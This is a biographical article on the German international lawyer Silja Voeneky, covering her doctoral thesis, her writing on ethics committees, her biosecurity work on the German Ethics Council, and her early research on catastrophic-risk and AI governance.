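# Silja Voeneky: from international law and the German Ethics Council to AI governance

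## How did Silja Voeneky become a professor of international law in Freiburg?

Silja Voeneky (also spelled Vöneky, born 1969) is a German international lawyer. She has been a professor at the University of Freiburg since 2010 and a judge on the constitutional court of Baden-Württemberg, Freiburg's state, since July 2024. Readers outside her discipline know her mostly for her work on artificial intelligence. In 2022 she and a co-author proposed that companies deposit money before they sell high-risk AI, and in September 2026 she called for an international treaty on AI.

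Voeneky came to technology law later in her career. Her doctoral thesis is about the environment in wartime, her second thesis is about ethics committees, and she has advised the German government on Antarctica since 2001. The University of Freiburg traces her AI research back to a group she led in Heidelberg, which studied how democracies decide ethical questions in biomedicine. That account comes from her own department's website, but her publications support it. Well before she wrote about AI, she was asking who may decide whether risky research should go ahead.

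The terms "public international law" and "soft law" recur throughout this work. Public international law binds states and international organisations, and states make it mainly by treaty and custom. Soft law consists of principles that states agree on without making them legally binding, but it can still matter a good deal. In *The ENMOD-Convention* (2020), a paper on the treaty against using the environment as a weapon, Voeneky classed the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 as soft law and called it a milestone for international environmental law.

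### Studies and the doctoral thesis

Voeneky studied law and legal philosophy in Freiburg, Bonn, Edinburgh and Heidelberg from 1989 to 1995. German lawyers take two state examinations, one after university and one after a practical clerkship. She passed the first in 1995, did her clerkship at the Kammergericht (Berlin's higher court), and wrote a doctorate at Heidelberg under the international lawyer Rüdiger Wolfrum.

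The University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae* gives 2000 for both Voeneky's doctorate and her second examination, while an older CV from the university gives 2002 for both. The earlier year is almost certainly right for the doctorate, because Springer published the thesis, *Die Fortgeltung des Umweltvölkerrechts in internationalen bewaffneten Konflikten*, in 2001, and the publisher of her second book also gives 2000.

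The 593-page thesis is about whether the environmental treaties that two states signed in peacetime still bind them when they go to war with each other. The question matters because the law of war's own environmental rules are weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross sets them out in *Protecting the Environment during Armed Conflict*. Armies must fight with "due regard" for the natural environment, and they must not use methods that they intend, or can expect, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage. Because the damage must meet all three conditions, this prohibition may not cover an attack that devastates a wide area for only a few seasons.

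Peacetime environmental law contains many more duties, and often more exact ones. It is hard to determine whether a belligerent still owes them, because most treaties do not mention war, and the Vienna Convention of 1969, the general treaty on treaties, expressly leaves open what happens to them when fighting breaks out. A lawyer who wants to hold an army to a peacetime treaty must therefore show first that the treaty survives the outbreak of war, and then that the special rules of war do not override it.

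Voeneky gave her answer in the title, where *Fortgeltung* means continued validity. She repeated it for English readers in two essays published in 2000. *A new shield for the environment* treated peacetime treaties as legal restraints on wartime damage. The other treated peacetime environmental law as a basis for state responsibility, the rule that a state owes reparation when it breaks an obligation. The second argument matters in practice because a state whose rivers or coast the fighting has poisoned can also claim for a breach of the treaty if the treaty continues during the war. Otherwise it must bring its claim under the law of war, which has a high threshold.

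Kirchner, in *Umweltschutz während bewaffneter Konflikte*, another German thesis on the subject, wrote that the conflicts in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo had made it urgent. The Red Cross returned to the topic in 2020 with new guidelines, but these again concentrate on how the law of war itself protects nature, so they do little to settle Voeneky's question. She later wrote the entry on the effect of armed conflict on treaties in the *Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law* and, with Wolfrum, the entry on protecting the environment in war. Editors tend to give such entries to people whose competence the field accepts, which is some evidence that colleagues received the thesis well, though not that they all agreed with it.

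### Heidelberg: from terrorism to embryos

In 2001 Voeneky became a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg. Besides doing academic research, the institute has supplied German diplomacy with legal expertise for a hundred years, according to *Vordenker des Völkerrechts* (Kiewitz, 2024).

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led Voeneky to her next subject, whether the law of war applied to terrorist acts and to the fight against them. The Bush administration described its campaign against terrorists as a war. The question resembled the one in her thesis, since both depend on which body of law governs a situation that its drafters had not had in mind. In 2004 she and three colleagues edited a volume of nearly 1,500 pages on terrorism and international law. In 2007 she published a critical comment in the *German Law Journal* on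 the papers and speeches of John B. Bellinger, the chief legal adviser to the US State Department. Bellinger replied in the same journal, which was an unusual response to a researcher who did not yet hold a chair. In 2008 a third lawyer, Gabor Rona, published an article on their exchange, according to the University of Freiburg's *Publikationen* (2025).

By then she had begun to move into biomedicine. She and Wolfrum edited *Human Dignity and Human Cloning* in 2004, and the Max Planck Society then gave her an independent research group on the democratic legitimacy of ethical decisions. The CVs date the group from 2005 or 2006, and both dates can be true. According to the University of Freiburg, the Society appointed her in 2005. MaxPlanckResearch's *Turning Morality into Legitimate Law* (2007), written while the group was at work, says she had studied the subject with the group since 2006.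 The group had a five-year term and closed in 2011.

Democratic legitimacy is the requirement that those who make binding decisions derive their authority from the people, usually through parliament. Voeneky's group asked how a law can meet that requirement when citizens disagree about the moral questions behind it. The standard cases were cloning, stem cells and assisted dying. She argued that modern societies have no shared moral standard on these issues that legislators could write into law, and that research advances so quickly that a new rule may be out of date before it is published. She gave the example of Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which bans cloning but, on some scholars' reading, does not cover the technique used to create Dolly the sheep.

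Parliaments have their own reasons for avoiding such questions. Cornelia Hagedorn, a doctoral researcher in the group who compared lawmaking in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, found that parties are internally divided on bioethics, so no party can set itself apart by legislating. The decisions are also painful. The easy course is to pass no law, and Hagedorn gave the example of Germany, which in 2007 had no statute on assisted suicide and dealt with such cases under ordinary criminal law. Other parliaments regulate only the points on which nearly everyone agrees, push a decision through by strict majority, or legislate on procedure but not substance.

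Voeneky had worked on one hard case herself, examining with Niels Petersen whether European Union law protects embryos outside the womb. They concluded that embryo protection at the European level was "more of a vulnerable plant than a strong tree". The obvious starting points are the guarantee of human dignity and the right to life. The dignity guarantee binds the Union, but they found that it does not protect the embryo in vitro. National laws did not provide a common standard either, because they ranged from research-friendly rules in the United Kingdom to strict protection in Germany.

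Disagreement is even harder to manage between countries. A national parliament can vote, though Voeneky doubted that a bare majority was enough to legitimise a decision on bioethics. A treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, so a majority cannot impose one on the rest. She cited the European Biomedicine Convention, whose negotiators came from fairly similar cultures but still failed to agree on detailed rules for predictive genetic tests or embryo research.

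Voeneky responded by focusing on the procedure for making a decision rather than on its content. People who cannot agree on a rule may still agree on a fair way to reach one. She looked mainly to national ethics councils, expert bodies that advise governments on moral questions, to improve the procedure. She rejected critics' fear that such councils lead to "expertocracy", in which unelected specialists take over decisions that belong to citizens. In her view, authority in a democracy should pass from the people to the government, which requires somebody to convey public argument to those who govern. She thought councils could do this well if their members were independent, came from several disciplines, and used their position to encourage public debate and make it more objective. Councils from different countries could also work out shared principles that states might later accept as international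 law.

This argument is attractive but limited. Someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life has little reason to accept a research permit just because a well-composed council debated it first. The case for councils was also, at this stage, mostly about institutional design. MaxPlanckResearch, the Max Planck Society's own magazine, wrote of "clear evidence" that councils could build consensus but gave no example of a council that had brought the two sides of such a dispute together. Voeneky also seems to have been aware of the opposite danger, since she published an essay on ethical expertise and "moral authoritarianism" in 2009.

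### The habilitation: when may an ethics committee decide?

That same year she completed her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Heidelberg. Candidates usually earn it with a second major thesis after the doctorate. Hers was published as *Recht, Moral und Ethik* (2010) ("Law, Morality and Ethics"), a 699-page book on the foundations and limits of democratic legitimacy for ethics committees. She set out what the German constitution requires of anyone who makes rules on morally contested matters, and concluded that ethics committees are justified, and sometimes required, but only under narrow conditions.

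The three words of the title mean different things, but people confuse them whenever they ask "may one do that?". In *Folgenreiche Forschung*, a profile of Voeneky's research, Bessert-Nettelbeck (2015) distinguished them using a hypothetical case in which a scientist looking for an Ebola vaccine alters the virus so that it can spread through the air.

- The legal question is whether the scientist breaks a rule that the state enforces. Probably not, in this case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids work on viruses for hostile purposes, but Voeneky pointed out that no rule dealt with the danger that others might misuse peaceful research. In a high-security laboratory the experiment was lawful.
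- Morality concerns what people around the scientist actually approve of or condemn. Would friends and fellow citizens think the experiment right?
- Ethics is the examination of those moral convictions, and of which should win when they conflict. The experiment endangers lives, but it might still be ethically justified if there were no other route to a vaccine that would save many more.

The distinction between morality and ethics is common in German legal writing. Albers (2004) drew it in much the same way in *Institutionalisierung von Ethikkommissionen*, treating ethics as reflection on morality, one level above it. The distinction has a practical use for Voeneky, because if ethics is a matter of reasons, some people can be better trained at it than others, and it makes sense to consult them. But skill at weighing reasons does not give anyone authority over other people, so the question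 of authority falls to the constitution.

The argument is roughly that the German constitution protects freedom of research as a basic right, and that a committee that can stop an experiment, or a code of conduct that requires scientists to abandon one, interferes with that right. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the legislature itself must settle the essential questions that touch basic rights. So scientists and their organisations cannot decide among themselves when researchers must give up a project to protect public health, however good their judgement. Parliament has to lay down the main rules, and a committee that can stop experiments needs a basis in statute.

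Voeneky still saw value in voluntary codes. She helped write the Max Planck Society's code on research risks, and she credited such codes with making scientists aware of how others might misuse their work. An organisation can also adopt a code much faster than parliament can pass a law, and the code may acquire legal weight later, for instance when a funder decides on a grant or a court decides on liability. But a code cannot make the weighing of risks and benefits democratically legitimate, or ensure that two laboratories in different cities get the same answer. She argued that for some kinds of high-risk research, only a national or European commission with a legal basis could do that.

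This may also explain why she praised ethics councils in 2007 but defended ethics committees only under narrow conditions three years later. A council that advises parliament leaves the decision to politicians whom voters can remove. Germany's statutory committees on human trials and stem cell research rule on individual cases, and their votes directly affect researchers. They need a stronger legal basis because they decide more than an advisory council does.

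### The "ethicalization" of law

Voeneky calls the wider trend *Ethisierung des Rechts*, the ethicalization of law, in which ethical standards govern matters that legal rules used to govern or do not yet cover. In a 2012 essay for the journal series *International Law and Ethics*, she described its forms in international law. Some treaties contain opening clauses, which give legal relevance to ethical standards from outside the treaty. Other forms are non-binding codes that call for ethical conduct, and ethics bodies.

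She did not think this trend was wrong in itself, because international law now aims at justice and peace in a broad sense and no longer just regulates how states deal with one another. But she worried about human rights, which rest on a particular kind of ethics in which each individual has claims that others may not sacrifice for a greater good. Other respectable ethical theories allow such sacrifices, so a treaty that refers simply to "ethics" could let in standards that weaken the rights states have already agreed to protect.

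She proposed conditions to prevent this. A standard can add to the law only if it is defensible as ethics, and reflecting the customs of a profession such as medicine is not enough. It must also not contradict human rights or the peremptory norms of international law, which are the few rules from which states may never depart, such as the ban on genocide. If a standard seems to conflict with these, lawyers must first try to interpret it in a way that fits, and must not apply it if they cannot. A sceptic might reply that someone still has to judge what is "defensible as ethics", and that this person will probably be another expert.

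Some biographical accounts credit Voeneky with coining the term "ethicalization of law", but this is hard to confirm. By 2009, sociologists were using *Ethisierung* for the habit of treating disputes about technology as ethical disputes, so at least the noun was in use outside law. In 2015, Voeneky herself said only that one could describe the tendency in this way. Her publication list does show sustained work on the idea, including a 456-page bilingual volume with the term in its title, which she edited with three colleagues in 2013.

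### The Freiburg chair and work for governments

After a temporary post at the University of Kiel, Voeneky took up the Freiburg chair in 2010. It covers public international law, comparative law and the ethics of law, which matches her two theses fairly closely. She has stayed there since, apart from a year as a fellow at Harvard Law School, and turned down an offer from the University of Graz in 2018.

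Alongside her academic career, she has advised the German government since 2001, including the Foreign Office and the environment ministry. She belongs to the German delegation at the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings, where the states that govern the continent make joint decisions about it. At these meetings she helped negotiate the liability annex to the treaty's environmental protocol, which covers who must pay when an operator causes an environmental emergency in Antarctica.

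Voeneky used the annex to illustrate how slowly treaties come about. In 2007 she told MaxPlanckResearch that the parties had needed 13 years to agree on the text, and that ratification, which would make it binding, would probably take another eight. UNESCO's declarations on bioethics were adopted quickly by comparison, because states more readily accept a text that does not bind them. Her forecast for the annex was too optimistic. In 2024 she and two co-authors published an article on why and how states should apply it provisionally, which makes sense only for a treaty that is not yet in force. The delay supports her point about speed, but while states could have had a declaration on Antarctica years earlier, operators would have owed nothing under it.

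In 2017, the Foreign Office appointed her to its advisory council on international law at the proposal of its legal department, according to her University of Freiburg CV. In the same year she joined the list of arbitrators at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The court has no standing bench. States nominate qualified people, and the parties to a dispute may choose arbitrators from among them. A place on the list is a mark of standing but does not mean that she has heard a case. Since 2019 she has also been an arbitrator at the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

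She holds her seat on the constitutional court of Baden-Württemberg part-time, alongside the chair. The state parliament elected her in July 2024 with 124 of 141 votes. The federal government had named her to the German Ethics Council in 2012, and that appointment shaped her later work the most. She had already written 699 pages on the legitimacy of ethics committees.

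## What did Voeneky do on the German Ethics Council?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) advises politicians on ethical questions, mainly in the life sciences, and encourages public debate about them. The government can ignore its advice. The Council took its present form under an act of August 2007, according to *German Ethics Council*, a web page by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics. Its 26 members come from science, medicine, theology, philosophy, law and other fields. The president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints them for four years, half on parliament's proposal and half on the government's. They may serve a second term but may not belong to any federal or state parliament or government, according to the Council's newsletter (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024).

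Voeneky was a member of the council from 2012 to 2016, on the federal government's proposal, and led its working group on biosecurity. There she had to help design an ethics body that would decide whether research goes ahead. Her habilitation had dealt with the conditions under which such a body may make that decision.

### Bird flu and the government's question

In 2012 a dispute broke out over experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. Two groups of researchers had altered bird flu viruses to spread more easily between mammals. Bird flu rarely infects people, but it often kills those it does. The researchers wanted to know which changes to watch for in nature. Their critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that somebody might use the published results to do harm.

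An American advisory board first told the journals to leave out important methods and data, and later agreed to revised versions of both papers. The World Health Organization (WHO) favoured full publication, with reservations. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for a year.

In July 2012 the German government asked the Council whether German law and the existing codes of conduct were adequate, and whether they gave funders enough guidance. The Council commissioned a legal report from Teetzmann (2014), a Freiburg lawyer, who thanked Voeneky for her many comments and published the report in the paper series she edits. The Council held a public hearing in April 2013 and presented its opinion, *Biosicherheit* (Deutscher Ethikrat 2014), on 7 May 2014.

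The word *Biosicherheit* in the German title covers both biosafety, which is protection against accidents such as a germ escaping from a laboratory, and biosecurity, which is protection against misuse, for instance by terrorists. The Council concentrated on biosecurity because, as its chair, Christiane Woopen (2014), noted in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“*, Germany already regulated biosafety heavily. The two overlap, since a locked door prevents both accidents and theft. They can also conflict, because if scientists keep a finding secret to prevent misuse, the people who plan laboratory safety cannot learn from it.

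Even within biosecurity, the Council wanted binding law only for dual use research of concern (DURC), which is research whose results others could misuse to threaten public health or national security. The Council's proposed legal definition also covered threats to the natural environment. It included only results that could be misused directly, so a finding that might help a criminal after years of further work would not count.

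Misuse is harder to assess than accidents. A laboratory can estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the possible damage by its probability. The probability of an attack depends on who wants to cause harm and what they can do, and nobody can estimate either well. The Council therefore relied mainly on the precautionary principle, under which people take reasonable measures against serious harm without waiting for certainty. It acknowledged that the principle does not settle every case, because stopping research can also lead to deaths.

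### The opinion of May 2014

The Council found many rules that touched on biosecurity but no coherent system against misuse, whether in German, European or international law. It made five recommendations:

1. Universities should teach biosecurity to students and doctoral researchers in the life sciences, and people who work in the field should receive regular training.
2. Universities, research institutes and learned societies should write one national code of conduct. Researchers would have to check their projects for possible misuse, look for a less risky way to the same result, and drop a project whose risks they could not justify. They would normally publish their results and hold them back only in exceptional cases.
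3. Funders should support DURC only if the lead scientist has accepted the code, and they should refuse money if a new DURC commission votes against the project.
4. Parliament should define DURC in a statute, set up the commission, and oblige researchers to consult it before they begin.
5. Germany should work for common standards in the European Union and for a treaty on the foundations and limits of such research. A non-binding declaration by the WHO or UNESCO could come first.

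The English summary of the German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) makes funding "contingent on approval" by the commission. This is slightly stricter than the full text, in which funding is refused after a negative vote. The difference is small in practice, since everyone planning DURC would have to ask for a vote.

The commission would consist of life scientists, security experts and people from civil society who know about biosecurity. The Council suggested attaching it to an existing body such as the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. Researchers would submit any project that fell under the statute before starting work. The commission would weigh the risks against the benefits, ask whether a less dangerous experiment would do, and vote on the project. It could recommend monitoring during the project and advise on research partners and publication. It would also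 take reports from whistleblowers and publish an account of its work every year.

The vote would not be a permit, so a researcher with private money could go ahead even if it was negative. Some members thought this too weak and wanted a federal authority to license DURC. Some also wanted to reverse the burden of proof for experiments that make a pathogen so much more harmful that its escape could start an epidemic of serious disease. Under their proposal, the commission would vote against such work unless it was likely to bring a direct, concrete and overriding benefit for protecting life or health. The Council adopted neither proposal as its joint position, but it did recommend that the government report to parliament every four years on how the procedure was working and whether permits had become necessary.

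### Research as a constitutional right

Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects freedom of research without naming any limits. Other constitutional values can still justify a restriction, and the Council had to weigh this freedom against life, health and the environment. The usual test is proportionality, which requires that a restriction pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and impose a burden that is not out of proportion to what it protects.

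The Council's plan follows this test fairly closely. It left most biosecurity-relevant research to the code and confined the legal duties to DURC, which Voeneky (2014) called a decisive limitation at the press conference. The majority also chose compulsory advice over permits, which would have restricted researchers more. A commission that assesses DURC needs a legal basis, so the Council wanted parliament to set rules for the commission's membership, appointments and voting.

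The burden would also have fallen on few people. The Council expected about ten cases a year in Germany, though Potthof (2014) pointed out in *Mehr Biosecurity!* that this was an estimate informed by American figures, not by a study of German projects.

### Why Voeneky wanted a statute

The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, disagreed with the Council. They thought scientists could regulate themselves, with ethics committees at their own institutions, and needed no statute. In June 2014, a month after the Council's opinion, they presented their own code for all dual-use research, not just biology.

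Voeneky answered them in an August 2014 interview, *Ethikrat*, and more fully in a paper, *Bioterrorismus im 21. Jahrhundert, Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Demokratie* (2015). Her main objection, which came from her habilitation, was that parliament must make the rules on when freedom of research gives way to the protection of life, because such rules need democratic legitimacy.

She granted that a rule can have another kind of legitimacy, "output legitimacy", if it solves the problem it addresses. But nobody had shown that codes prevent misuse, or even that they change how scientists behave. A code also binds only the members of the organisation that adopts it, and often no one enforces it. The Max Planck Society's code at least provided for an ethics commission that could make binding decisions, but the new DFG and Leopoldina code did not.

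The point about evidence also applies to her own proposal, because a DURC commission was untested and she could not show that it would stop a terrorist either. Her case for a statute is stronger on legitimacy than on effectiveness.

She took the same direction because of how she viewed risk. She argued that an attack with a pathogen from a laboratory is improbable but possible, and that the damage could be catastrophic. In such cases, it is rational to reduce the risk as far as possible, or even to exclude it. She added that the state may not wait, because it has a duty to protect life. But excluding the risk may mean giving up research that would help against the next epidemic, which is the dilemma the Council had described.

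Voeneky nevertheless opposed general bans. A ban has to define exactly what it forbids, so it soon falls behind the science, and it drives funding away from the whole field. A commission that applies criteria set by parliament can judge experiments that no one foresaw when the law was passed. She later proposed an expert commission for AI too. She was similarly cautious about banning publication. By the time a paper is ready, the knowledge already exists and can spread in other ways, so it is better to intervene when a funder decides on the grant.

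In some respects she went further than the Council. She told her interviewer that the commission could forbid individual projects, although the majority had proposed only an advisory vote. A year later she wrote that an advisory vote was enough because it would bind researchers in practice, but she noted that German law already required permits for drug trials, stem cell research and research in Antarctica. In the same paper she defended a special burden of justification for experiments that create new epidemic risks, a requirement that only part of the Council had supported.

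She also took this position outside Germany in 2014, as a founding member of the Cambridge Working Group, an international group of scientists, lawyers and public health experts. The group called for researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Such a pause is compatible with her opposition to permanent bans but stricter than anything the Council's majority had recommended. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain new experiments of this type.

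### Objections from both sides

Many infection researchers accepted the Council's aims but opposed the commission it proposed. In November 2014 two networks of researchers on zoonoses, diseases that pass between animals and people, responded in the *Stellungnahme der Nationalen Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen und der AG Zoonosen und Infektionsforschung* (Nationale Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen und TMF, 2014). They supported a national code, offered to help write it, and agreed that someone outside the project should analyse the risks of dual-use experiments beforehand. But they thought their field had enough supervisory bodies and wanted to give the task to the Central Committee on Biological Safety (ZKBS), which already advised on genetic engineering.

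Both sides wanted an outside check, which narrows the dispute considerably. Voeneky replied in her 2015 paper that the ZKBS had no biosecurity experts and worked only under the Genetic Engineering Act, which does not cover all DURC. Parliament could presumably have changed both by amending the act. She said that enlarging the committee would not fix the structural problem, but she did not explain why in any detail.

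Critics of genetic engineering were mostly pleased. Potthof wrote for the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group that had called on Chancellor Merkel in March 2012 to have the altered viruses destroyed. He found the Council's demands close to his own, but he wanted tighter limits on publication, with details that carried a considerable risk of misuse going only to selected experts. He thought the danger was growing as more laboratories became able to synthesise genes from published sequences, and complained that the Council had not addressed this.

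### What became of the recommendations

The Green party took up the Council's plan in September 2015, in a motion by Gehring, Ebner and colleagues (2015), *Biosicherheit bei Hochrisikoforschung in den Lebenswissenschaften stärken*. The party asked the government for a law with a DURC commission and for work towards a treaty. The Bundestag debated the motion in June 2016, and Gehring called it the first parliamentary initiative on the subject in his speech, *Rede zum grünen Antrag „Biosicherheit bei Hochrisikoforschung in den Lebenswissenschaften stärken“* (2016).

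By then the research committee had recommended rejecting it. The two governing parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, voted against, and the Left abstained. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2016) records their reasons. The Christian Democrats feared for the freedom of research and doubted that a commission would judge the risks better than the scientists doing the work. They also rejected the idea, which Voeneky shared with the Greens, that a positive vote would relieve a researcher of responsibility.

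The Social Democrats wanted to see how self-regulation worked first. They said that the state could withhold only its own funding, and that a commission might have stopped Ebola research for which everyone was later grateful. The government also preferred self-regulation, although it conceded that this could offer only limited protection against deliberate misuse, particularly by terrorists. It promised to consider around the end of 2017 whether a law was needed.

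Germany did not set up a DURC commission but built up the system that the DFG and the Leopoldina wanted. The two organisations set up a joint committee in 2015, and research institutions have their own ethics committees for security-relevant research (KEFs). The government said it would award life science grants in line with this procedure, which partly follows the funding recommendation but does not require a vote from a statutory commission. Scientists also got a common code, broader than the one the Council had proposed, though Voeneky pointed out in 2015 that universities still had to adopt it. The Leopoldina reports a 2023 conference on teaching and still lists teaching among the joint committee's future tasks.

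Between 2016 and 2023 researchers and institutions brought 124 cases to the local committees, which rejected nine of them outright, according to the science news service idw. That is about 15 cases a year, but the figure can't be used to check the Council's estimate of ten, because the committees deal with every discipline. Leopoldina's 2022 announcement of updated recommendations, *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung*, includes software vulnerabilities and radicalisation among its examples, as well as viruses. The low number of rejections could mean that the committees are lenient or that the projects were mostly harmless.

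Parliament returned to the subject in November 2023, when it debated a motion by the far-right AfD to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A 2024 Deutscher Bundestag report shows that all the other parties on the research committee opposed a ban. The liberal FDP said it wanted to follow the Ethics Council's advice, but the committee did not revive the plan for a statutory commission. The DFG and Leopoldina have since extended their model rules for the local committees, most recently in December 2025.

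## How did Voeneky come to work on AI governance?

Voeneky came to AI through her work on catastrophic risk. She was a fellow of the Human Rights Program at Harvard Law School in 2015–2016, while she was still on the Ethics Council. The University of Freiburg dates her research on risk governance in AI and biotechnology to that fellowship.

Her talks in April and May 2016, two at Harvard and one at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), were broader, covering existential risks in general. According to the list in the University of Freiburg's *Responsible AI*, her first talk with AI in its title was in March 2017, at the British Embassy in Berlin. *Silja Vöneky*, a speaker profile for the Berlin digital conference re:publica in May 2018, lists the governance of catastrophic risks among her main fields but not AI, although it announces her next fellowship, on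 autonomous intelligent systems. So AI was probably one of several dangerous technologies she considered at Harvard, and it became a subject of its own over the next two years.

In a footnote to *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Voeneky explained the background of her AI research. She credited her Heidelberg group and the Harvard fellowship, and did not mention the Ethics Council. Her biosecurity work for the Council also seems likely to have led her to AI, since it too dealt with improbable events that could do enormous damage, but this is inferred from the dates and the subject.

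### Catastrophic risk as a human rights problem

The main result of the Harvard year was a book chapter, *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). An existential risk is a possible future event that could cause human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk is one that could kill a very large number of people or destroy a major part of the earth. In the chapter, Voeneky set a higher threshold for global catastrophic risks, the death of most people. She dealt only with risks from scientific and technical progress, because people create these and are fully responsible if the damage occurs. She objected that the debate on how to govern such risks had ignored human rights law.

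She gave a German audience a version of the argument in July 2017 and published it as *Regeln für Ungeregeltes?* (2018) ("Rules for the Unregulated?"), which refers readers to the chapter for more depth. She began by pointing out that AI had no treaty like the ones states had agreed to early on for outer space, which included a liability convention in 1972. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor crashed in Canada six years later, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, though it never expressly accepted Canada's claim.

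Voeneky argued that states already had duties. Human rights treaties require a state to protect life as well as refrain from taking it, so it must also take proportionate measures against threats from private parties. She extended this duty from concrete threats to risks, even improbable ones, arguing that the worse the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before a state must act. The state must at least assess the size of the risk, then reduce it by means that are neither ineffective nor disproportionate and that include the companies based on its territory. A state that knowingly ignores such a risk may owe reparation if the damage occurs.

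She acknowledged that international lawyers dispute this extension, and she cited fairly little authority for it. One source was a draft commentary on the right to life, written for the UN Human Rights Committee, under which states should address general conditions that may eventually threaten life, such as industrial accidents. The other was a 2010 German case brought by a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, would create black holes and destroy all life on earth. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the woman's complaint as inadmissible, but found that the German government had a duty to assess the risk and had met it by doing so. The court was applying the German constitution, not a treaty. The case also suggests that the duty may be easy to satisfy, if a government can meet it by commissioning a report.

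Voeneky answered the objection that human rights protect individuals, not humanity, by arguing that humanity consists of individuals. In 157 countries, people born today can expect to live for more than 70 years, so she argued that states should look about 70 years ahead. She did not claim that human rights protect future generations. This makes her argument easier to defend in law, but it leaves out what many writers on extinction consider the worst part of extinction, the loss of everyone who would have lived later. The time frame is still long enough to cover AI, because the forecasts she cited were for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, by 2075.

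### What would make the rules legitimate?

In her habilitation, Voeneky had looked to parliament for legitimacy. The world has no parliament, so in her chapter in *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder* she relied on rights that nearly all states have accepted by treaty and that courts and UN bodies can apply. This approach fits the book's introduction, in which she and her co-editor Neuman considered the view that a law must meet at least minimal standards of justice to be legitimate.

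She rejected any scheme that rests on utilitarian arguments alone. Regulators cannot simply weigh benefits against risks, because nobody can quantify either the eventual benefits of basic research or the risk of misuse. Human rights law protects freedom of research as part of freedom of thought and expression, so basic research has weight even if no one can name a use for it. It also allows states to restrict that freedom to protect life and health. Voeneky thought that if human rights could support such a scheme, that would undermine some scientists' claim that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants".

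Human rights give only general guidance, however. As a first step she wanted a soft law declaration, perhaps from the UN General Assembly, to spell out the duties of states and companies. She put forward four principles for it, after discussing the cases with Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School:

- Those who promote research with high risks to human life should have to show that its advantages outweigh its disadvantages.
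- International law may oblige states to ban an experiment or product that carries a catastrophic or existential risk and has no prospect of a concrete benefit.
- If a technology puts humanity at risk, humanity should share in its benefits.
- If the probability of great harm and the probability of great benefit are both unknown, a state may let its democratic process decide whether to restrict the technology.

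Advanced AI seems to belong under the last principle, which leaves the most unresolved. A vote in one country cannot give consent for people elsewhere whom the technology might kill. The second principle is stricter, but it would rarely apply to AI, since almost any AI product promises some concrete benefit.

The chapter deals with AI directly. In 2020 Vöneky referred readers to it, from page 160 on, for a governance framework for superintelligent AI. Since the chapter runs from page 139 to page 162, AI seems to have been an application of the argument and not its main subject.

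### Insects, viruses and the Biological Weapons Convention

Cambridge University Press put the chapter online on 5 October 2018. On the same day, the journal *Science* published *Agricultural research, or a new bioweapon system?* by Reeves, Voeneky and colleagues (2018), which drew far more attention. The article was about Insect Allies, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA was paying for work on insects that would carry genetically modified viruses to crops in the field, where the viruses would alter the plants. The stated aim was to protect harvests from drought, pests and other threats.

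The legal argument rests on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies their type and quantity. It also bans equipment for delivering such agents in war. The Max Planck Society's *A step towards biological warfare with insects?* (2018) reports that the authors saw no compelling reason to use insects to spread the viruses, and thought that the results would be easier to use for destroying crops than for improving them. Other states might therefore regard the viruses as weapons and the insects as their means of delivery. Voeneky said that the programme could be seen to violate the convention if DARPA's stated motives were not plausible.

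The authors made a conditional charge and did not accuse the United States of building a weapon. They also worried that other countries might start their own programmes in response. DARPA's programme manager, Blake Bextine, replied in *The Washington Post* that the work was solely for peaceful purposes. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, he added that agricultural safety agencies had reviewed it and that the researchers kept the insects in total containment. Containment prevents accidents, but the authors were mainly asking whether the peaceful purpose was believable, and DARPA's statement could not convince governments that distrusted the agency.

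In her earlier biosecurity work, Voeneky had stressed that the Convention does not stop third parties from misusing peaceful research. In this article, she instead used the treaty to demand an explanation from the state funding the research. She could not have made the same argument about AI, because no treaty required states to justify AI research as peaceful.

### The Responsible AI group in Freiburg

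Later that month Voeneky opened a research group on AI at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS) with Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist, Philipp Kellmeyer, a neurologist and neuroscientist, and Oliver Müller, a philosopher. It began as a one-year research focus and became a longer project, according to FRIAS's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. The group gives its dates as 2018–2021, while Voeneky's CV lists her as a fellow until 2022.

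The four wanted to know whether existing laws, treaties and codes of conduct could govern how people and intelligent systems interact, and who should be liable when something goes wrong. They also planned to study technical safeguards and what these systems mean for philosophical theories of action. Guests spoke on subjects such as self-driving cars, free will and the precautionary principle. Voeneky also gave talks on the topic in Beijing and Seoul in September 2019.

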